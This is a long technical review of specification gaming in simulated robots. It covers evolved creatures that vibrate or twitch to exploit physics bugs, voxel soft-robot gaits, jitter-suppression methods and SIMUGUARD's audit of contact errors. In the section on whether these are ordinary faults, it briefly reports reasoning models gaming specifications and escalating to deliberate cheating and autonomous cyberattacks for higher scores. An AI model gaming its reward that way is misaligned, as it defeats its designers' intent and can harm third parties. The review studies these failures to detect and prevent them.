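The word "wiggle" appears in the list's summary but not in Ha's text. The list links to Ha's animation, so whoever wrote the summary probably saw the robot wiggle there. PyBullet's standard Minitaur task has an optional penalty for shaking, but its default weight is zero. If Ha kept that default, the robot was penalized for shaking only through the energy it used. The wiggle could have been a fast vibration or a clumsy walk.

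### Vibrating for the reward

The designers of the soccer robot that vibrated against the ball presumably rewarded touches as a step towards playing well. The list credits the story to a 1999 paper by Ng and others on reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for progress towards a goal.

Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, as Krakovna and colleagues note. A potential-based reward gives every state a value Φ and pays the agent for the change in that value:

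F = γ·Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

The discount factor γ sets how much the agent values reward one step later. If γ is 1, and Φ is 1 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 otherwise, the robot gains a point each time it touches the ball and loses one each time it breaks contact. A robot that touches the ball five times a second for ten seconds would get 50 points under a plain reward for touching, but at most 1 under this rule.

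The soccer robot's vibration would earn the same reward under perfect physics, so a more accurate simulator wouldn't have stopped it. The vibrating soft robots gained energy from the simulated floor, and a better reward for distance wouldn't have fixed that.

### What the retellings leave out

The table traces the six entries that involve shaking or sliding.

| Entry | Credited original | Route to the list | Missing from the entry |
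| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitching | Sims, 1994 | Lehman and colleagues | The water and the Euler integration |
| Floor collisions | Cheney and colleagues, 2013 | Lehman and colleagues | The vibration, and the long timesteps for small bodies |
| Walking up walls | Stanley and others, 2005 | Lehman and colleagues | The bug in Torque and its repair |
| Self-intersection | Code Bullet, 2019 | Peter Cherepanov | The timestep and any repair |
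| Minitaur | "Otoro", 2017 | Branwen and Olsson | Ha's name and the smaller ball |
| Soccer | Ng and others, 1999 | Branwen | The size of the reward and any repair |

The "twitching" entry could mislead someone looking for the evidence, because it gives the title of Sims's video, "Evolved Virtual Creatures", but links to his 1994 paper, "Evolving Virtual Creatures". That paper doesn't describe the twitching, and the 2013 paper credited for "floor collisions" doesn't mention that exploit either. The detailed accounts of both exploits date from 2018.

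Details from one story also appear in retellings of another. The list's "clapping" entry attributes the swimmers' "free energy" to the creatures that knocked their body parts together, and leaves out their jumping.

Sims's warning also changed. Tassa and colleagues end their quotation just before the words "by the evolving creatures" and apply it to learning agents. The warning may well hold for learning agents, but Sims's experience was with evolution. Tassa and colleagues also leave out his reservation about debugging a simulator this way.

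Of these cases, the sliding walker has been retold at the greatest remove from its source. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, cites the DeepMind essay for "a virtual body" that used a simulator bug to "scoot horizontally". The summary is accurate but omits Box2D and the overlapping legs, both of which anyone would need to reproduce the bug.

### Debugging, false assumptions or ordinary faults

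Lehman and colleagues see these exploits as useful for debugging, since evolution exposes faults that would otherwise stay in the software. Their strongest example is from 1997, when Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They created forces so large that the stored number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft. Feldt's experience led to ideas about using evolution to test software, which helped start the field of search-based software engineering.

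In another story from the collection, William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next result broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration, possibly because they wanted a problem solver rather than an "edge case detector".

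Evolution is also an uneven test of a simulator, because it favours only the errors that raise the score. If a simulated floor took too much energy out of every bounce, creatures would evolve not to bounce, and the error might go unnoticed for years. A high score by itself doesn't reveal an exploit, so Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look regularly at what their simulated solutions do.

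Krakovna and colleagues argue that when an agent exploits a simulator bug, the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction, meaning that the designer's picture of the task contains a false assumption. They admit that simulator bugs can seem amusing and irrelevant to the real world, which has none, but say the same problem can arise there. For example, the designer of a traffic management system might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes, and a capable agent might find one.

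Much here supports the view they argue against, that these are ordinary software faults with little wider meaning. Explicit Euler integration adds energy to a simulation even when nothing is learning, and a PyBullet humanoid flew away under random commands. The repairs reported for the soft robots, such as more damping and a better choice of timestep, are routine in numerical simulation.

That view doesn't explain why such rare faults keep turning up in the results. Suppose a fault helps one random design in a million. A person trying out the simulator would almost certainly never see it, but the soft-robot study ran about a million trials for each version of the experiment. If those trials had been independent random designs, there would have been a 63% chance of at least one meeting the fault. Selection would then have copied any design that benefited from it. This may be why the NERO robots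 developed their wiggle so consistently.

The physics exploits can't show whether the problem extends beyond simulators, because each depends on a software fault. Experiments on physical hardware are better evidence. Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip to tell two frequencies apart. It worked perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature. It also got worse when Thompson disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, apparently because they affected it electromagnetically. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a circuit that was supposed to produce its own oscillation but instead became a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. In both cases, the designers had wrongly assumed that only the intended connections mattered.

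More recent cases also support the DeepMind essay. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) cites many publicised examples since late 2024 of specifications being exploited by reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering. MIRI describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks, all in pursuit of higher scores. Those attacks are similar to the danger described in the traffic example.

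A twitching swimmer moves only because evolution found a numerical error. These cases suggest that repairing one simulator won't prevent the next exploit, because the search will keep producing agents that test the designer's other assumptions.

The essay's view also has a weakness, because "false assumption" can describe almost any surprising result, including a good one. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell a welcome novel solution from an unwelcome one. Rerunning the simulation of a shaking robot with a shorter timestep can't settle that question, so the designer still has to decide whether a gait that still works at the shorter timestep is acceptable.

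## Vibration as a common gait of evolved voxel robots, 2019 to 2024

In *Biodiversity in Evolved Voxel-based Soft Robots*, Medvet, Bartoli and colleagues (2021) classified 5,200 simulations of evolved soft robots by eye and labelled 992 of them (19%) "vibrating". This gives a frequency for vibration in one kind of simulated robot, which the collections of anecdotes can't provide.

The robots were two-dimensional and had up to 25 square voxels on a 5 × 5 grid. Each voxel had a small neural network that took the voxel's area, velocity and contact with the ground as inputs and could output a new command at every timestep, whereas the muscles of the 2013 voxel robots ran at a preset frequency. The bodies and the networks both evolved. Fitness was the distance travelled over flat ground in 30 simulated seconds.

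### Counting the vibrators

Medvet and colleagues sorted the gaits into four classes. Galloping robots repeatedly leave the ground. Crawling robots stay on it and move by contracting and expanding. Vibrating robots move much like crawlers, but so fast that an observer can hardly tell which parts are touching the ground. Idle robots stand still or shake without getting anywhere.

| Body shape | Robots labelled | Vibrating | Share of all | Share of those not idle |
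| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blob | 1,757 | 534 | 30% | 52% |
| Legged | 1,396 | 210 | 15% | 23% |
| Other | 2,047 | 248 | 12% | 19% |
| All | 5,200 | 992 | 19% | 30% |

More than half of the blobs that moved did so by vibrating, perhaps because a compact body has no limbs to swing. These shares come from a labelled sample of robots drawn from whole evolutionary runs, which include many poor robots that selection later removed, so the share among the final winners could be higher or lower.

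To sort the 30 million robots from all their runs by gait, Medvet and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels. It correctly classified 78% of the labelled robots held back from training, compared with 37% for always guessing the most common class. Its accuracy may be lower for vibration, but Medvet and colleagues don't report accuracy for each gait. Some of the classifier's inputs describe how the robot's centre of mass moves, but only at frequencies up to 10 Hz, and these robots can receive commands that alternate at 30 Hz. The other inputs describe which parts of the body touch the ground, summarised over half-second intervals, which hides any fast pattern.

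In the final populations, the robots that this classifier labeled legged crawlers had the highest median distance, and those it labeled vibrating blobs came second. Medvet and colleagues compared several search algorithms and two ways of encoding the controller, either one network copied into every voxel or a different network for each. They report how these choices affected distance and diversity, but not how many vibrators each one produced.

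*Factors Impacting Diversity and Effectiveness of Evolved Modular Robots* (Pigozzi, Medvet and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, used a 10 × 10 grid and dropped the "vibrating" label. It put vibrating robots in a class called "other", along with idle robots and any gait the labeller couldn't name. With most of the search algorithms, the fastest robots had irregular bodies and an "other" gait. Many of these were probably vibrating, since idle robots can't have been the fastest and Pigozzi and colleagues say that vibrating robots reached very high fitness. The exception was an evolution strategy, whose fastest robots had limbs and jumped. Terrain also affected gait, with the best robots rolling downhill and most of the best ones crawling uphill.

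The new labels also imply that vibration was common. Pigozzi and colleagues labelled 1,555 robots, at most 75 of which were slower than 2 m/s. They put 744 in the "other" class, so at least 669 robots moved at 2 m/s or more without jumping, walking or rolling. It isn't clear how many of those vibrated.

Medvet and colleagues say their result confirms an earlier finding that vibration often evolves as an effective way to move. They cite a 2016 article by Joachimczak, Suzuki and Arita on soft robots that change form during their lives. *From tadpole to frog* (2015), a conference paper on the same idea, describes robots that grow from a single cell into a "larval" body suited to one environment, such as water, and later change into one suited to another. Medvet and colleagues quote no figure from the 2016 article, so it adds little to the count, but it does suggest that vibration isn't limited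 to robots made of square voxels.

### Why the controllers shake

Medvet and colleagues suggest two reasons why vibration evolved so often. The fitness score didn't account for energy use, so a wasteful gait didn't lower it. The networks also passed signals to their neighbours, which probably favoured fast rhythms.

An example illustrates the second reason. The simulator's timestep was 1/60 s, and a signal took one timestep to reach the next voxel. Two neighbouring voxels can each reverse the sign of the signal they receive and send it back. If both signals start near +1, both are near −1 one timestep later and near +1 again after the next. This cycle takes two timesteps, so if the same signals drive the muscles, both voxels receive commands that alternate at 30 Hz. If only one voxel reverses the sign, the cycle takes four timesteps, which gives 15 Hz.

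Neither rhythm requires a clock or a sensor. The signals fade unless the product of the two connection weights has a magnitude greater than 1, but evolution can reach such weights with a few mutations. A 1 Hz stride is harder to produce this way because each cycle would have to last 60 timesteps. A slow rhythm would more likely have to come from the sensors responding to the body's own motion.

In *Optimizing the Sensory Apparatus of Voxel-based Soft Robots through Evolution and Babbling*, Ferigo, Medvet and Iacca fed the controller a 1 Hz sine wave to help useful rhythms emerge. Faster rhythms were still possible, because the network could react to its sensors at every 1/60 s timestep. A voxel that expands when it touches the ground and contracts when it doesn't would bounce at whatever rate its body allowed.

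### A muscle with no speed limit

Fast commands would matter less if the muscles were slow to respond. In this simulator, a command instantly changes the resting length of the springs in a voxel, and the voxel then takes time to follow.

Ferigo and colleagues give the area of an unloaded voxel as A·(1 − ρ·f), where A is its normal area, f is the command, between −1 and 1, and ρ is the largest change allowed. Medvet and colleagues used voxels 3 m wide. If ρ is 0.2, switching from full expansion to full contraction shortens each side by about 60 cm, from 3.29 m to 2.68 m. If the command alternated at every timestep, the side would have to change length at 36 m/s to keep up.

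The sudden change also alters the energy stored in the spring. Let k be the spring's stiffness, x the amount by which it is stretched when the command arrives, and Δ the reduction in its resting length. The stored energy was ½k·x² and becomes ½k·(x + Δ)², so the command adds

k·x·Δ + ½k·Δ²

For a spring at its resting length, x is 0 and the command adds ½k·Δ². The table uses an invented stiffness of 100 N/m and the 60 cm change.

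| Spring when the command arrives | Energy before | Energy after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed by 60 cm | 18 J | 0 J | −18 J |
| Compressed by 30 cm | 4.5 J | 4.5 J | 0 J |
| At its resting length | 0 J | 18 J | +18 J |
| Stretched by 30 cm | 4.5 J | 41 J | +36 J |

An 18 J gain could lift 1 kg by almost 2 m. The energy comes from work by the robot's muscles, so it isn't free energy in the sense used here. The simulation is unrealistic because the muscles can do any amount of work instantly and the fitness score doesn't include a penalty for that work.

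How much energy a robot gains depends on when the commands arrive. If they alternate so fast that the voxel barely moves, the spring is always about 30 cm from its new resting length, and switching adds no energy. The gain is largest when the command to contract arrives while the spring is already stretched, which happens when the commands are synchronized with the body's own oscillation. Evolution could achieve this by adjusting the body, the controller or both. It could also exploit simulation errors where the robot meets the floor, since a robot shaking at 30 Hz completes a cycle in two timesteps. Medvet and colleagues don't report checking for such errors.

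### Limiting the command rate

In *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, Mertan and Cheney (2024) used Evolution Gym, in which voxels change length gradually. They also asked the controller for a new command only at every fifth timestep, to limit "high-frequency dynamics that might lead to unstable behavior". If "timestep" here means Evolution Gym's usual control step, of which there are 50 a second, the controller gave ten commands a second and could shake the robot at no more than 5 Hz.

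Even so, the best robots used the fastest rhythm available. Mertan and Cheney compared neural controllers with a fixed one that switched every muscle between full expansion and full contraction at each permitted step. The fixed controller performed better in all four combinations of terrain and body size, with ten runs for each. The neural controllers could have learned the same alternation, since they received a signal that distinguished odd from even steps. They think the fixed controller did better because evolution searches body shapes more effectively when the controller isn't changing too. Their result therefore doesn't show that the fastest permitted rhythm is the best, and they don't report a run without the limit.

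A slower controller doesn't correct the contact physics either. In *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) still use Evolution Gym and describe its floor as penalty contact with friction.

Another approach makes frequency an explicit setting. *Robustness for Free* (2023) used the same simulator as Medvet and colleagues, but with a five-voxel biped whose three columns followed sine waves. The search could adjust only five numbers: a shared amplitude, a shared frequency and a phase for each column. The frequency has a fixed range, so the researcher's choice of range determines whether a vibration gait is possible.

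In *Evolutionary Synthesis of Sensing Controllers for Voxel-based Soft Robots*, Talamini, Medvet and colleagues (2019) evolved three-dimensional robots with two kinds of controller. One moved every voxel in a 40 Hz sine wave, so those robots vibrated by design. The other was a neural network with sensors, which could change its commands at every 0.14 ms timestep. In 1.4 simulated seconds on flat ground, the best worm-shaped robots travelled an average of 146 mm with the sine waves and 3,012 mm with the network. The gap was much smaller for a three-legged body, which travelled 550 mm with the sine waves and 636 mm with the network.

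Talamini and colleagues credit the sensors, and observed that the worms with networks often moved like real worms. But the networks could also use a slower or faster rhythm than 40 Hz. Testing a network without sensors, or one with sensors and a limited command rate, would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Physical robots that travel by vibration

Vibration also moves real robots. *Adaptive and Resilient Soft Tensegrity Robots* (Rieffel and Mouret, 2018) describes a robot built as a tensegrity, a structure in which stretched elements hold stiff ones in place. It had six carbon struts held together by 24 springs, and three motors with off-centre weights shook the struts. The robot was 13 cm long and weighed 89 g.

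The robot learned its gaits on a real floor. A learning algorithm set the speeds of the three motors, a motion-capture system measured how far the robot moved in three seconds, and the algorithm used that distance to choose the next speeds. The algorithm's starting assumption was that fast motors would work best. After 30 trials, or 90 seconds of movement, the median speed over 20 repeats was 11.5 cm/s, compared with 5.4 cm/s for random search with the same number of trials. The fastest gait reached 15 cm/s, more than one body length per second.

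Rieffel and Mouret also built a rigid copy, with small carbon rods in place of the springs. It learned to move at 7.1 cm/s, so a stiff body can travel by shaking against the floor. The springs made the robot about 60% faster and more than doubled how far the ends of the struts moved up and down. In slow motion, the ends of the struts appear to take steps.

The robot learned on hardware partly because vibration is hard to simulate. Rieffel and Mouret note that vibration produces unpredictable motion even on a perfectly uniform surface. It also used a lot of energy. At its top speed the robot drew 3.5 W, or 262 J to move each kilogram one metre. This supports Medvet and colleagues' suggestion that penalizing energy use would make vibration less common.

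Other machines use vibration to steer or to cross rough ground. *FAVbot* (2025) describes a tiny robot with a camera and a single vibrating actuator. Its bristles have different shapes and resonate at different frequencies, so it turns by changing the vibration frequency. heise online's *Leafbot* reports on a soft robot with curved legs that moves only by vibration and can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees.

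### Telling a real gait from an exploit

One way to test whether a voxel robot's vibration would work in reality is to vary the drive frequency and record the robot's speed. A robot that really resonates should be fastest near frequencies set by its mass and stiffness, while one that depends on a timestep error should be fastest at frequencies tied to the timestep.

*Scalable Simulation and Demonstration of Jumping Piezoelectric 2-D Soft Robots* (2022) swept the drive frequency of a flat soft robot, both in simulation and on hardware. The real robot crept forward like an inchworm at up to 3 Hz, moved backwards fastest at 8 Hz and moved forwards fastest at about 14 Hz. The simulation showed the same pattern, including the reversal, which a simulator error would be unlikely to reproduce at the right frequency. *Automated design of soft-rigid hybrid robots for dynamic locomotion* (2026) reports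 a similar match. Optimisation gave a drive frequency of 10 Hz, and the physical robot was fastest at 11 Hz, with 12 and 10 Hz close behind.

The usual check, a rerun with a shorter timestep, can mislead for the robots that Medvet and colleagues evolved, because their networks ran once per timestep. Cutting the timestep from 1/60 to 1/240 s with no other change would make the two-voxel loop described above alternate at 120 Hz instead of 30 Hz. The robot might then stop travelling because its controller had changed, even if its gait was sound. For a fair test, the simulator would have to hold each command, and each signal between voxels, for four of the shorter timesteps. Later tools automate such reruns, but they would also need to keep the command rate fixed.

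A robot could pass that test and still depend on muscles that change resting length instantly, which is physically impossible. Spreading each change over, say, 50 ms would show how much of the robot's speed came from instant actuation. If the robot lost nearly all its speed, the gait would count as a simulator exploit, though the flaw would be in the muscle model rather than in how the simulator handles time or contact.

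Neither Medvet and colleagues nor Pigozzi and colleagues report any of these tests on their vibrating robots. Pigozzi and colleagues did add a little noise to the sensor readings, and vibration still evolved often, so it probably doesn't depend on exact sensor values. Both papers predict that the vibrating robots would be slower if built. This is reasonable, since no real muscle changes length instantly, but a slower robot might still travel by vibration, as the tensegrity robot does. Nobody can yet say how many of the 992 vibrating robots were exploiting the simulator. The code for the experiments is public, so rerunning them wouldn't require building anything.

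## Suppressing jitter for real robots and auditing simulators, 2018 to 2026

Medvet and colleagues didn't build their vibrating voxel robots, so it hardly mattered that the muscles were physically impossible, but physical realism matters a great deal when a policy has to run on a real machine. Researchers who train legged and humanoid robots in simulation have developed several ways to suppress jitter, most of which leave the simulator's contact physics unchanged. In October 2026, a tool called SIMUGUARD offered a way to find errors in the contact physics.

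### What shaking does to a real robot

*Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (2019) describes policies that changed their commands very quickly and performed very well in a simulation that left out the robot's flexibility and drive-train friction. On the real robot, the same quick changes could cause oscillations and even destabilise it.

*Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023) reports a similar mismatch. Its baseline policy, trained with simulated motors that followed every command perfectly, performed worst on the real humanoid and made the feet collide. In one test where the feet didn't collide, the motors' torque became unstable during parts of the stride and the joints made an audible noise.

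*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) explains one source of jitter. Reinforcement learning adds random noise to the commands so that the agent tries new actions. Some of the resulting fast signals happen to score well, and the policy learns to reproduce them. This adds to the tendency towards bang-bang control when the reward penalizes commands only lightly.

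In these reports, jitter disrupts an intended movement and isn't how the agent travels. Xie and colleagues do mention one possible vibration gait. They say that the simple linear policies Mania, Guy and Recht published in 2018 exploited high-frequency leg motions, but they don't say whether those motions depended on a simulator error.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes failed transfers mainly to motor behaviour and communication delays, and adds that inaccurate ground contact makes gaits significantly worse. A survey, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), describes two responses, making the simulator more accurate and training the policy to cope with its errors.

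### Slowing the commands

The usual remedy for jitter is to add a penalty to the reward at each control step:

r = −w·‖a(t) − a(t−1)‖²

Here a(t) is the set of commands at control step t, and w is a weight the researcher chooses. Suppose a joint's target angle switches between +0.1 and −0.1 radians at every control step, with 30 steps a second. Each change is 0.2 radians, so the penalty is 0.04w per step. If the target swings smoothly over the same range once a second, the average penalty is about 0.0002w per step.

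The penalty discourages shaking but doesn't rule it out. Gym's walkers get about one point per control step for each metre per second of speed. With w = 0.1, the shaking joint would lose 0.004 points per step, which is the reward for moving at 4 mm/s. If the shaking moved the robot faster than that, it would still increase the total reward.

A low-pass filter smooths the commands directly, for example by mixing each new command with the previous output:

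b(t) = (1 − α)·b(t−1) + α·a(t)

With α = 0.2 and 50 commands a second, this filter reduces a 25 Hz shake to 11% of its size and a 1 Hz swing to 87%, and delays the swing by about 72 ms. Xie and colleagues warn that filters make a character respond less well to pushes and can spoil fast movements. If the filter is present during training, the policy can learn to undo part of its effect by giving larger commands.

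Researchers can also lower the control rate. *Tune to Learn* (2026) found less high-frequency oscillation on real robots when the policy gave fewer commands per second, probably because the joints had time to settle between commands.

These methods may not stop a shake that the contact model itself produces. If the commands stay constant, the shake is not penalized and the filter has nothing to smooth.

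### Making the policy less sensitive

A policy can also cause shaking by amplifying small sensor errors. If a joint command changes by 10 units for each unit of change in a sensor reading, a sensor error of 0.01 changes the command by 0.1.

*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which appeared at a robotics conference in 2021, introduced conditioning for action policy smoothness, or CAPS. It adds two penalties during training. As *L2C2* (2022) writes them, they are

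½λ₁·‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖² + ½λ₂·‖μ(s) − μ(s̃)‖²

where μ(s) is the policy's average command in state s. The first term compares this command with the one for the next state, s′. The second compares it with the command for s̃, a slightly altered copy of s, and so penalises overreaction even if the robot never visits the altered state. The inventors of CAPS expected the second term to matter more for transfer to real robots. *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023) reports that CAPS made a quadrotor drone's control much smoother and reduced its power consumption. But *L2C2* cautions that too much smoothing can keep the agent from learning the best policy.

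In 2024, Chen and colleagues proposed Lipschitz-constrained policies for humanoids. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier humanoid studies used the method mainly to reduce oscillation. *DAMP* (2026), a humanoid study that also uses it, gives the penalty as

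E[‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²]

This is the average squared sensitivity of the chosen command's log-probability to the state. Despite the name, the penalty encourages a limit on the policy's response but doesn't guarantee one. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) describes a stricter alternative that divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input.

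Xie and colleagues instead penalise the policy's full Jacobian, the table of how much each command changes with each part of the state. With an ordinary network, this made training iterations about 1.5 times slower. They therefore designed a network that takes only the reference motion as input and outputs a matrix, which converts the character's state into commands. This matrix is the Jacobian, so the penalty takes almost no computation.

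### Measurements with and without the remedies

Xie and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo to imitate recorded movements. They measured how much of the energy in its command signals was above 10 Hz, which they take as roughly the limit of human control. They averaged each measurement over three training runs.

| Training method | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
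| No smoothing | 8.8% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| Penalty on command changes, w = 0.01 | 9.2% | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| Penalty on command changes, w = 0.1 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Penalty on command changes, w = 1 | 1.5% | failed to learn | 0.5% |
| Lipschitz penalty | 9.5% | 33.5% | 21.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Jacobian penalty, new network | 0.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |

The best weight for the penalty on command changes depended on the task. A weight of 1 gave smooth walking but prevented the humanoid from learning a backflip, while 0.01 did not improve walking.

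The Lipschitz penalty did poorly, but the comparison may be unfair. In Xie and colleagues' formula, its average size is the Jacobian penalty multiplied by the variance of the exploration noise, which was 0.01. They gave both penalties the same weight, so the Lipschitz penalty was about 100 times weaker if their code matches the formula.

Xie and colleagues also ran their new policies on Spot, a four-legged robot, which paced and hopped while swinging an arm. The figures in the table come only from simulation, so they don't show how much each remedy would help on hardware. They also cover a narrow range of frequencies, because the policy gave 30 commands a second and so could command a shake of at most 15 Hz.

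A Jacobian penalty limits how strongly the policy reacts to the state, but the commands can still change quickly over time. Xie and colleagues think this may be why the penalty worked less well for the backflip. A policy that receives a clock signal or a fast reference motion could still shake for the same reason.

Jitter can also make a simulation fail. In *Neural Assistive Impulses*, Wang and Benes (2026) trained animated characters to perform impossible moves, such as dashing sideways in mid-air, using artificial pushes on the body. Removing two terms that regulated the pushes raised the jitter score from 2.29 to 3.45, and the pushes caused "severe numerical instability in the dynamics solver". The researchers had supplied the outside force on purpose, so this was neither a simulator exploit nor a vibration gait.

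In a separate comparison, a simpler controller that pushed all the time jittered more on all six moves. On four of them, it also matched the reference positions more closely, so it would have scored higher if only position were measured.

### Realistic motors

Simulated motors often produce whatever torque the policy outputs, while real ones take time to respond. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a review, calls motor behaviour a dominant source of modelling errors. It describes two remedies: modelling the motor with equations or training a neural network to imitate it.

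*Booster Lab* (2026) describes setting the simulation's torque and speed limits from measurements of the Booster T1 humanoid's motors. Its developers also added the inertia of the spinning rotors to the simulation. Through a gearbox with ratio N, a rotor of inertia J adds N²·J to the joint, so even a small rotor can matter. If N is 20 and J is 0.00005 kg·m², the joint gains 0.02 kg·m².

Suppose the joint moves a foot with an inertia of 0.01 kg·m² and its motor can produce 10 N·m. Reversing the motor every 20 ms would swing the foot through 5.7 degrees without the rotor's inertia, but only 1.9 degrees with it, because the rotor triples the total inertia. A realistic motor can therefore make a vibration gait much less effective, even without a penalty on shaking.

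*Towards bridging the gap* (2025) found that policies trained without a motor model could fail even at low speed. Its method, PACE, fits the simulated joints to about 20 seconds of movement recorded with the robot's legs in the air. Policies trained with the fitted joints walked on real robots without further training, which is good evidence that motor errors were the main obstacle for those gaits. But data recorded in the air can't correct errors in simulated ground contact, so a policy could still exploit them within the motors' limits.

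### Randomised physics

Another approach is to vary the simulation during training so that the policy can't depend on one exact set of conditions. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi added noise to simulations of small wheeled robots for much the same reason. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes a policy trained on 30 versions of the four-legged robot ANYmal with randomly varied inertial properties.

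Randomisation discourages tricks that work only at particular settings, but it may not remove an error that every version of the simulation shares. The bouncing 1 g body from the introduction to simulators is an example. The table shows the result for a body exactly at the surface at the start of a 5 ms timestep, with its mass varied by 20%.

| Mass | Speed on arrival | Speed on leaving | Energy, as a multiple of the start |
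| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 g | 0.50 m/s | 1.06 m/s | 4.5 |
| 1.0 g | 0.50 m/s | 0.75 m/s | 2.25 |
| 1.2 g | 0.50 m/s | 0.54 m/s | 1.17 |

The body gains energy at all three masses, so an agent that learned to hit the floor at this phase would benefit in every version.

Acosta, Yang and Posa note in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) that researchers rarely randomise any contact setting except friction. They compared three simulators with 550 recorded tosses of an acrylic cube onto a wooden table. The measured friction coefficient was 0.18, but the values that best reproduced the tosses were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. The fitted friction probably compensated for other errors in the contact models. A friction range centred on the measured value could therefore miss the setting at which a simulator is most realistic.

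A more accurate contact model addresses the error itself, as the revised timestep calculation did for the 2013 soft robots. The 2024 review describes work by Choi and colleagues, who simulated ground ranging from soft sand to hard asphalt. Policies trained on this simulated ground did better on similar real terrain than policies trained with rigid contact.

### Scores that hide a broken simulation

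A University of Tsukuba student who was evolving soft robots got a fitness curve that rose and then levelled off, as it should in a successful run. The supervisor asked for a video of the best robot, which showed it flying away. The university's blog post *EC surprising us again* (2026) attributes the flight to a bug in the physics simulation. It doesn't name the simulator, explain the bug or mention vibration, so it describes a simulator exploit but gives no evidence of a vibration gait.

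*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines neural networks that predict how the ANYmal robot will move and can replace a physics engine during training. The networks' prediction accuracy didn't show which of them would produce policies that could walk. When the researchers tested the policies in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot, those from every network they had trained from scratch fell over or stood still.

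A contact error may last only one timestep, so a video can show that something went wrong without showing why. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIMUGUARD, which looks for such errors in tests of robot arms. The paper studies objects thrown out of place, not gaits. The errors usually made the robots fail the task, and the robots had not learned to cause them.

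### How SIMUGUARD works

SIMUGUARD attaches to a benchmark's own test program. At every timestep, it records the motor commands, the position and velocity of each body, and the contacts, including their impulse and penetration. It then applies three tests:

1. An object must have touched something in the last 40 ms, be moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and have changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one 4 ms timestep. It must also travel at least 4 cm within 240 ms, and either fly free for 16 ms or stay in violent contact with its container.
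2. Its peak speed must be more than 1.5 times the speed it could have gained by falling, √(2g·Δz), where Δz is the height it has dropped. This excludes objects that simply fell.
3. It must also be moving at least 1.5 times as fast as anything the robot was using to carry or push it. This excludes cases like bread inside a basket that the robot shoves.

To replay a trial, SIMUGUARD rebuilds the scene and applies the recorded commands from the first timestep. It can't start from a state saved partway through the trial, because PhysX, the engine in three of the five benchmarks, doesn't restore contacts exactly. Replays of 96 failed trials matched the recordings bit for bit over 2.4 million timesteps. During a replay, researchers can change one setting shortly before the suspicious event and see whether the outcome changes.

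### The can in the basket

In one trial, a robot placed a 10 g can in a basket and let go. Within one timestep, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s while no part of the robot touched it. The can gained 2.4 J of energy with no physical source and flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

PhysX had calculated that the can was 27.5 mm inside the basket wall, when the two pieces were actually 21 mm apart. The engine uses small triangles to find the distance between two shapes, and version 5.3.1 treated some of them as having no area. Its cut-off was fixed, so it wrongly rejected triangles as large as a right triangle with two 1.8 cm sides. The engine then measured to the wrong side of the thin wall and pushed the can out of an overlap that didn't exist.

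Zhou and colleagues reran 21 failed trials of this task in which such an ejection occurred. In each rerun, they changed one setting 0.1 s before the first ejection. The speeds in the table also include reruns of 16 trials that had succeeded despite an ejection.

| Change | Failures that became successes | Typical peak speed of the can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look for contacts only at very short range | 19 of 21 | 0.91 m/s |
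| Separate overlapping bodies at no more than 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Make the can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| Use more solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

Running more solver iterations, which should make the solution more accurate, did not help here because the solver was solving the wrong problem. In a separate test with 300 resting positions of the can, extra iterations nearly doubled the speed at which the can left the basket.

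The engine's correction settings also matter. Bullet pushed the can out of a 20 mm overlap at about 1 m/s by default, and at about 10 m/s when Zhou and colleagues raised its error correction to 0.8. JJJK had raised the same kind of setting to 0.9 for the humanoid that flew away.

Limiting the separation speed treats the symptom, and when Zhou and colleagues left the limit on for whole trials, one policy's success rate at placing objects in a basket fell from 90% to 50%. They then corrected the cause by using the much smaller cut-off from PhysX 5.4.0. Across five container tasks, that policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials, up from 89, and none contained an ejection. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed.

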